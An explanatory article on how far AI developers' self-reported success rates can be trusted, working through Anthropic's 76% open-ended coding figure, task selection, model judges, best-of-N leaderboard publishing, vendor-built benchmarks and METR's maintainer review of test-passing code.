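# How reliable are success rates that AI developers report on tasks they chose themselves?

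## What goes into a success rate that a developer reports?

A success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an AI system completes. AI developers publish success rates when they release a model and, increasingly, when they describe how their own staff use one. The developer often picks the tasks, defines success and decides who grades the attempts. A score that the model's developer produced and published is called a first-party result, while a score that someone else produced is a third-party result.

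The arrangement matters most for open-ended tasks, which have no full specification and no answer key. Anyone can check the answer to a sum, but if the task is to find out why a network slows down under load, somebody has to judge whether the attempt was good enough.

### A figure from June 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how far AI systems now help to build their successors. The article reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks inside the company in May 2026. That was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, when the rate was about 26%.

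The tasks came from Anthropic's employees, who work with Claude Code, a program in which Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands for a user. Each session counts as one task, and engineers opened these sessions to solve problems in their own work rather than to test Claude. Favaro and Clark described one case from the open-ended tier, which they defined as problems that nobody has clearly specified and for which the engineer cannot say in advance what a right answer would be. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the incident with some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days of ordinary work. The case is more clear-cut than the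 tier's definition suggests, because the engineer could judge a fix by whether the jobs stopped crashing.

The chart that the figure comes from has three other tiers: trivial, routine and substantial. Anthropic did not explain who or what assigned sessions to the tiers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a language model did. It also gives approximate rates for every tier.

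| Tier | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

A session counted as a success if Claude "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections". This is strict in that a session would fail if Claude needed a correction from the engineer to reach the right result. But the published wording covers only what happened in the session, so a fix that the engineer accepted and then discarded the next day would presumably still count.

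Anthropic used a Claude model, which it called a Claude judge, to grade work that was also done by a Claude model. In AI testing, a grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a test program, a person or a model, and a language model in that role is called a model judge.

Favaro and Clark warn under the chart that changes in workloads can cause short-term fluctuations in the rates. The tasks in May differed from those of the previous November because employees hand over different work as the tool improves. Even if the model stays the same, the rate falls when employees start to trust it with harder problems and rises when they start to delegate vague but easy errands that they used to do themselves.

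There is good evidence that such shifts were under way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of Claude Code users in general, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Work also changed quickly inside the company, where Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, counted six hours of interactive agent work for every hour of employees' work by August. Favaro and Clark warned only of short-term fluctuations, but a steady change in the work would also distort a six-month trend.

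A reader would need the number of sessions behind the 76%, the judge's error rate and an interval of uncertainty, but Favaro and Clark did not give them. They did give a count (129) and a check on the judge for the article's separate test of whether Claude picks better next steps than researchers do.

How much the missing session count matters depends on how the figure is used. If the open-ended tier held 100 independent sessions in May, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 8 points on either side of 76%. With 1,000 sessions, it would be under 3 points. Chance couldn't explain a rise of 50 points even with only 20 sessions at each end, but it could explain the gap between 76% on open-ended tasks and "over 80%" on substantial ones. These margins don't include errors by the judge, and if it errs mostly in one direction, adding sessions won't correct the bias.

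Anthropic disclosed more about the same kind of data in its study of Claude Code users, published later the same month. It reported that the sample covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, and that it excluded the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. It checked some of the automatic labels against activity logs, and conceded that such labels are hard to validate because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

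### Four choices

Anyone who produces a success rate must decide which tasks to include, how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use, what counts as success, and who scores the attempts.

The task set is the collection of tasks used to compute the rate. The target population is all the tasks that a reader takes the rate to describe, and it is usually much larger. In the Anthropic case, the task set is the May 2026 sessions by the company's staff that ended up in the top tier, but a reader may take the 76% to describe open-ended programming by anyone. Anthropic's staff are unusual users, and success rates differ between users. In the broader study, sessions by people whom the classifier rated as novices at their task met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or better, with the kind of work and its estimated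 value held constant.

A success rate also depends on what the task set was built for. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, recommends two kinds of test collection. One is meant to show where the system still struggles, so its pass rate should start low. The other is meant to catch when something that used to work breaks, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. By design, the same model would score badly on the first and almost perfectly on the second.

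A success rate also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools, time and number of attempts. A more generous harness usually yields a higher score. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, describes a small case from 2024. OpenAI reported 88.7% for its model GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge after prompting it to reason in steps. GPT-4o got 87.2% under the method that OpenAI used for the rival models in the same comparison.

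The number of attempts can change a score much more. Suppose a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that all *k* attempts succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 75% and three attempts, the same model scores about 98% on pass@k and about 42% on pass^k. Pass@k suits a user who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose customers expect the right result every time.

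When a success rate is computed from work sessions, it is unclear what counts as one attempt. Claude may try five fixes in a session before one works. An engineer may give up on a session and start a new one, which would put one failure and perhaps one success in the data for a single problem. The engineer also supplies context and answers questions during the session, and so is in effect part of the harness.

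A success rate depends on how the developer defines success. In the study of Claude Code users, 91–92% of sessions by intermediate-to-expert users achieved at least partial success, but only 28–33% achieved what Anthropic called verified success. For that, the classifier had to judge a session a full success, and the session had to show at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests or committed code. A definition can also be too narrow. Anthropic recounts that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a public test that involved booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

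Finally, the developer chooses how to grade the work, and each kind of grader has drawbacks. A test program is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a correct solution that its author did not foresee. Engineers calibrate the other graders against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive. Model judges can grade free-form work in bulk, but they may give different scores to the same work. In its guide, Anthropic advises calibrating them frequently against expert judgement where quality is subjective.

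Anthropic also says in the guide that a good test task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict of pass or fail. This matters for the 76% because an open-ended task, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, will often not meet that standard. The verdict on such a task depends more on the grader than it does on any other kind of task.

### Public benchmarks, in-house benchmarks and real usage

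In one article, Favaro and Clark drew on three kinds of task set, which differ in what an outsider can do with them.

A public benchmark is a shared collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets the code of an open-source project and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, the model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Several developers can report scores on the same tasks, and an outsider with access to the model can rerun them.

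An in-house benchmark also has fixed tasks, but the developer wrote them and runs them itself. At each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. The result is a speedup, not a success rate, but it can also be compared across models because the task is fixed. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic cautioned in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and told readers to look instead at the comparison between models on the same code.

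The 76% is the third kind of rate, computed from real usage. It covers tasks that somebody needed done, which no benchmark can fully reproduce. But the November and May models didn't get the same tasks, so comparing their rates is less reliable than comparing results from the speedup test, where the tasks stay the same.

Usage data and benchmark results can look very different for the same model. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic's researchers compared their own usage data with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even at the 99.9th percentile, the model worked for only about 42 minutes at a stretch. The researchers explained that the figures are compatible because METR measures a task's difficulty in human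 time, in an idealised setting where no one interrupts, while the usage data record how long the model ran before it stopped to ask something or a user interrupted it.

### Why developers test themselves, and who relies on the result

Developers have some good reasons for self-testing, starting with relevance. Favaro and Clark wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which public benchmarks cannot measure because the work happens inside the company. Engineers also need their own tests to notice when a change has made a product worse or to decide within days whether to adopt a new model.

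Another factor is who has access to the data and the model. A handful of companies hold the data on how people really use AI, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. In the pilot project it describes, three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data for them. Even when a model is on public sale, an outsider may not be testing what the developer tested. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic screened prompts to its model Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects, and in Claude Code a weaker model answered the flagged ones. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task.

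Cost also gives developers a reason to use sessions that employees have already run. Testing a model on open-ended work is expensive. One research project that Anthropic gave to a team of Claude agents took 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. Existing sessions cost nothing extra to produce, and a model judge can read them without taking up a week of anyone's time.

Developers also keep some evidence secret, for commercial reasons and arguably for safety reasons. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn of 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

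Chan observed in 2024 that people use developers' scores to decide which company is ahead and which model to adopt. He also thought that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but that the headlines mislead. People who repeat a figure tend to leave out its qualifications. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeated the 76% and the 50-point rise, but left out that Claude was the judge, how success was defined, and the warning about workloads.

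Forecasters rely more on the trend in a success rate than on its level. Favaro and Clark did so themselves when they judged that AI progress was unlikely to stall, partly because every capability they could measure, including success on open-ended tasks, had followed the same upward curve without bending. A flaw in how the rate was produced would therefore affect the forecast too.

Governments and safety reviewers are the remaining audience. When the article came out, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to take the subject to lawmakers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular public measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures from within the company.

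Developers already use internal measures in decisions about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites them in concluding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. Outsiders can interpret such evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models of mid-July, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

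## How much can the choice of tasks change the number?

The same model can score 76% on one task set and 41% on another without any change in its abilities. Simple arithmetic shows how.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the tasks are easy, its success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If only 30% are easy, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. In general, a success rate is a weighted average:

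success rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p* is the model's success rate on one kind of task, and *w* is that kind's share of the task set, which depends on whoever chose the tasks. Readers with a different mix of work can substitute their own weights (software reliability engineers call a set of such weights an operational profile), but only if the developer reports a separate rate for each kind of task.

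Dropping tasks can also change the rate. Suppose a developer starts with 100 tasks, drops 20 and reports 61 successes on the remaining 80, a rate of 76%. If the model would have failed all 20 dropped tasks, its rate on the full set is 61%. If it would have solved all of them, the rate is 81%. The reported rate matches the rate on the full set only if the model would have solved about three-quarters of the dropped tasks, which readers usually can't check.

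A developer can also run several tests and publish the best result. Suppose it runs ten equally good tests, each with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error is the typical size of the error from chance, and it is roughly 3 points for a test of about 200 tasks when the success rate is near 76%. Any single result is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the ten will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points. A model with a true rate of 76% would then score almost 81% on average. The average excess is 1.7 points with two tests and 6.7 with fifty. It is also proportional to the standard error, so it is larger for smaller tests. With only 50 tasks per test, the best of ten would average about 9 points too high.

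This last bias arises only if somebody sees the results before choosing, so a developer can avoid it by naming in advance the test that it will report. Likewise, a developer that decides beforehand to drop every task that needs internet access can't adjust the rule to improve the score. Such an exclusion is legitimate if the developer states the rule, because the rate then applies to a narrower target population. But fixing the rule early doesn't make the weights fair, because a developer that knows from experience where its models do well can choose those tasks before running anything.

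### Moments when a researcher went wrong

One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the weights can matter. In sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged to have proposed the better step 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

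The researchers had chosen badly at every one of these moments, so the result doesn't show that the model has better research judgement than they do. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the model's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in research, the model would win about 42% of the time. Detours would have to make up about two-thirds of all decisions before it won more often than it lost. Most real decisions probably fall somewhere between a detour and a strong move, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the result depends on the mix.

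Anthropic disclosed how it had picked the moments and warned that the test was not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. It ran the second set to check whether the Claude judge was biased towards suggestions from Claude models. A strong bias would have shown up there too, so the 20% rules one out, although a milder bias could remain.

The test is more useful for comparing models, since all of them were tested on the same 129 moments. But the margin of error on each rate is more than 8 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

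### When developers drop tasks

The worst case for exclusions is often much worse than what happens in practice. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that human developers screened for quality, though some are still faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Anthropic later repaired the tasks it had left out and used all 500.

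If a model solved 75% of the 477 tasks, its rate on all 500 would be between about 72% and 76%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Leaving those tasks out could change the order of two closely matched models, but it couldn't make a poor model look like a good one.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need network access. It calculated that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. For GPT-5 Mini, which has published results for every task, it found that leaving out the 16 would lower the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run, so these were not simply the hardest tasks. A developer that excludes tasks should do roughly the same by giving a technical reason, stating how many it excluded, calculating the worst case and estimating the actual effect.

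When more tasks are excluded, the worst case is no longer informative. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied how coding models handle the short, casual requests that people really write. They started with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and its harder relative, SWE-bench Pro. Their method required each task description to contain every type of information they planned to add or remove, and only 403 did. They dropped another 22 because a model judge found faults in how their software had broken up or reworded the descriptions. That left 381 tasks, less than a third of the original set. If a model solved half of these, its success rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

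Kim and colleagues therefore compared the 381 tasks with the 848 they had excluded. They found that models didn't solve the selected tasks more often, and that these tasks didn't involve smaller code changes or concentrate in particular software projects. A developer could run the same comparison on its in-house tasks, but an outsider can't without data on the excluded ones.

Choosing tasks includes choosing their wording, which the experiment shows can change the success rate. In a sample of real requests, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. When Kim and colleagues reworded the 381 tasks to match the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 4 to 8 points, with an average of 6.4, and one model moved from fourth place to second. The drop may be larger than it would be for typical benchmark tasks, because the selected tasks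 had unusually complete descriptions and rewording could remove more information. The test also covered only the first message, while a real user can add details when the model goes wrong.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

The clearest case of choosing among results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

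On Chatbot Arena, developers could test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's contests between models from January to March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

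The objection to this practice is that the best-of-ten calculation also applies here. A variant's measured score is its real quality plus chance error, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

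Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is true, as each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about the size of the effect. Their simulation produced inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

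A rough calculation gives an effect closer to Arena's estimate. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. That means about three extra wins in every hundred votes against an equal opponent, which is small but enough to overtake several models when scores are close together. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

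Arena also argued that such testing helps developers find their best model, which is a real improvement. The criticism can still be right, because if the variants differ, the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from luck. The right remedy is to collect new votes after the winner is chosen, since those measure only quality.

Arena has since applied this remedy more widely. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if more than ten models had been in testing at once. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar mark to any model that was in anonymous testing before its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and has kept a log of changes to its method since July 2025. It did not adopt the researchers' main proposal, to publish every score, including those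 of private variants. Developers may still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw the variants they don't want.

Frequent testing also lets the developer collect users' prompts and train on them. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. Still, the experiment shows that a task set can stop being representative for a model whose developer has prepared for it.

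Developers can make a similar choice among whole benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records which benchmarks 11 major developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% each appeared in only one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

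Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as flexible marketing material than as standard instruments. The counts alone don't prove that anyone hid a bad result. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the top score, and a developer with a specialised product needs specialised tests. But if only one company reports a benchmark, readers can't compare its score with a rival's, and they can't tell how many other benchmarks the company ran but didn't report.

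### Benchmarks by companies that sell coding agents

A company can also build the benchmark on which it reports its own products' results. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, did so with FrontierCode in June 2026. The benchmark aims to measure whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Its score is stricter than a test of whether the code runs. A solution gets points for meeting weighted criteria, but it gets zero if it fails any criterion that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

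Cognition has reason to know where coding agents fail, since it watches customers use one. It also gave up some control over the tasks by having more than 20 developers write them for open-source projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task.

The first version of the benchmark had 150 tasks in three nested sets. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. If each task counts equally, it must have scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. A developer could truthfully report 13% or 52% for the same model, depending on the set. Lu and colleagues published all three scores and drew attention to the lowest to show that the benchmark was still hard.

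They also tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem) and reported the best result. Choosing the best result this way probably adds little to the success rate, because they averaged five runs at each level and users can choose the level themselves.

In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the new model's result on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark. Cognition had by then revised the benchmark to version 1.1, which gives a run zero if the model consulted sources that contained the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at a much lower cost. Further down, Cognition reported results on three other benchmarks. SWE-2 was ahead of Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 but far behind on Terminal-Bench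 4, where it scored 27.3% against 55.8%. The claim that the two models were nearly level therefore held for most of the benchmarks in the table, but not for a reader who cared mainly about the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.

Seven weeks later, Cognition replaced the tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same eight models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
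|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, and its distance from the leading model grew from under 5 points to almost 22. This is weak evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark, because Kimi K3, the model Cognition used as the starting point for SWE-2, fell by slightly more. The two strongest models lost about 10 points each and all the others lost 19 or more, so the two groups seem to differ greatly in ability, which the old tasks didn't show.

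The choice of tasks is only part of the explanation. Cognition drew the new tasks from 55% more projects and made them larger, but it also added 43% more of the criteria that can reduce a score to zero. Nobody can separate the two effects using the published scores. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a comparison in which its own model did badly. Outsiders also now have some access to the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that publishes *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, runs its own implementation with 132 tasks.

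New tasks don't always change the results this much. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR added tasks to the collection behind its task-length estimates and moved to new testing software, most of the new estimates stayed within the old margins of error. The growth trend looked slightly different.

### A research problem with a clean score

Task selection is also a problem in open-ended work, because tasks with a numerical score are the easiest to report on. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which a team of Claude agents did AI safety research on their own. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

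Success on this problem has a natural scale. The floor is the performance of the weak supervisor on its own, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60%, the ceiling 80% and the score 75%, the method would recover three-quarters of the gap. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

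The difference is too large to dismiss as luck. But it comes from one problem, and few research problems have a known floor and ceiling and a score that a program can calculate after each experiment. Such a score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works, and these agents had 800 hours of combined working time, perhaps ten times what two people would have in a week. The agents would have much less to guide them on a problem where researchers disagree about what counts as progress.

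Anthropic said that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. This may be because the agents had partly found methods that suited this particular setup, although there could be other reasons. The 97% is good evidence that agents can run a research project once someone has turned it into a measurable target, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed on research problems in general. Measuring that would require a sample of problems that nobody had picked for their clean scores.

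### When users choose the tasks

Anthropic's 76% figure comes from sessions in which engineers chose which tasks to give Claude, and they had good reason to consider whether it would succeed.

Users can inflate the success rate by keeping hard tasks for themselves. Suppose an engineer has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and the model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. If she gives it all 100, its success rate is 55%. If she learns what it is bad at and keeps 40 of the hard tasks, it solves about 47 of the remaining 60, or 78%. The rate rises by 23 points because she has become better at choosing tasks for the model, even though the model hasn't changed.

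Selection by users can also hide progress. Suppose a new model solves 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, better than the old model on both. Impressed, the engineers delegate more hard tasks, and the share of easy ones drops from 80% to 30%. The overall success rate falls from 76% to about 64%, and someone who saw only that figure would think the new model was worse.

Both processes probably occurred at Anthropic. The company reported that staff were using Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up jobs. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Tasks like these were missing from earlier figures because nobody would have started them, and they could be easier or harder than the tasks those figures covered.

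Reporting a separate success rate for each tier of difficulty, as Anthropic did, removes part of the problem, because delegating a larger number of trivial tasks doesn't affect the rate in the open-ended tier. But the tasks within a tier can still change. A better remedy would be to keep a sample of tasks from November and give the same ones to the May model. This is easy with a bug that has a test program, but much harder with an open-ended session, where the engineer answered questions along the way and the failing system has since changed.

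The success rate in Anthropic's open-ended tier rose from 26% to 76% in six months. If the success rates were 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, as in the first example, the share of easier tasks in that tier would have had to rise from about 9% to 80% to produce this increase with no improvement in the model. Such a large shift is hard to believe, particularly as the rates rose in the other three tiers too. A smaller shift is quite plausible, though, and if the share of easier tasks had grown by 20 percentage points, this alone would account for 14 of the 50 points.

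## What counts as success, and how much does the definition matter?

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the success rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on how success is defined. Definitions differ on whether to count a code change that passes every test but is too messy for the project to accept. They also differ on whether an agent succeeds if it finds the cause of a crash without fixing it, fixes it on the third try, or fixes it only because an engineer told it where to look.

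### Passing the tests or getting the code accepted

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as a success if it passes the project's tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked how many passing changes would also satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests had rejected good work.

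METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers reviewed each one much as they would in their normal work, decided whether to accept it or request revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written changes. All of them had already passed a real review, so the 68% shows how much reviews of the same code can differ. METR therefore expressed each score as a percentage of the human baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. On this scale, the benchmark's automated grader gave scores 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points.

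METR also asked the maintainers to rate each change's progress towards one they could accept, from 0 to 100%. These ratings give a third definition of success, between the other two. The table shows average unadjusted rates, calculated from the counts and gaps that METR published. Changes that failed the tests count as failures in every row.

| Definition of success | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
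|---|---|---|
| Passes the benchmark's tests | about 56% | 100% |
| Maintainer rates it at least 80% of the way there | about 32% | about 85% |
| Maintainer would accept it | about 21% | 68% |

Whether to adjust for the human baseline depends on what the rate is meant to measure. The 21% estimates how often a model's first attempt would pass a single review. The adjusted rate, a little over 30%, is a better guide to the quality of the work if maintainers reject good code from models about as often as they reject good code from people. The baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. With a baseline anywhere between 55% and 81%, the adjusted gap would be between 18 and 30 points, so the gap remains across that range. It also appeared in each of the three projects.

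A stricter definition can also make progress look smaller. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only because the code was badly written. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

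The evidence on the overall trend is much weaker. Across the five models, the maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. But METR helped the models in one way by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though a good code change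 normally includes new ones.

That concession helps explain why AI did even worse in an earlier, smaller study. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The tasks were also much bigger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of code rather than about 17.

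Newer models write better code, but they too can score badly under a strict human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's real work. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, but none met what Epoch AI called its employee standard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also used some tasks that call for judgement. One was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), considered none of them useful.

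These results matter for open-ended work because no test program could have graded it. But when every model fails, the success rate can't distinguish a model whose work needs an hour of correction from one whose work is useless, and it can't show improvement from one release to the next. A standard so lenient that nearly every model passes has the same weakness.

### Anthropic's definitions of a successful session

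Most work in Claude Code never goes to an outside maintainer, and much of it has no tests. In its study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic couldn't see what became of the work or ask users whether they were satisfied. Instead, it used classifiers, which were language models instructed to read a transcript and assign a label.

The first classifier labeled whether the person had succeeded, partially succeeded or failed in what they set out to do, or whether the session had no clear goal. A second rated the evidence of success on a scale whose top score, 5, meant several hard signals, such as committed code that matched the task, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. A third rated the evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts and complaints from the user.

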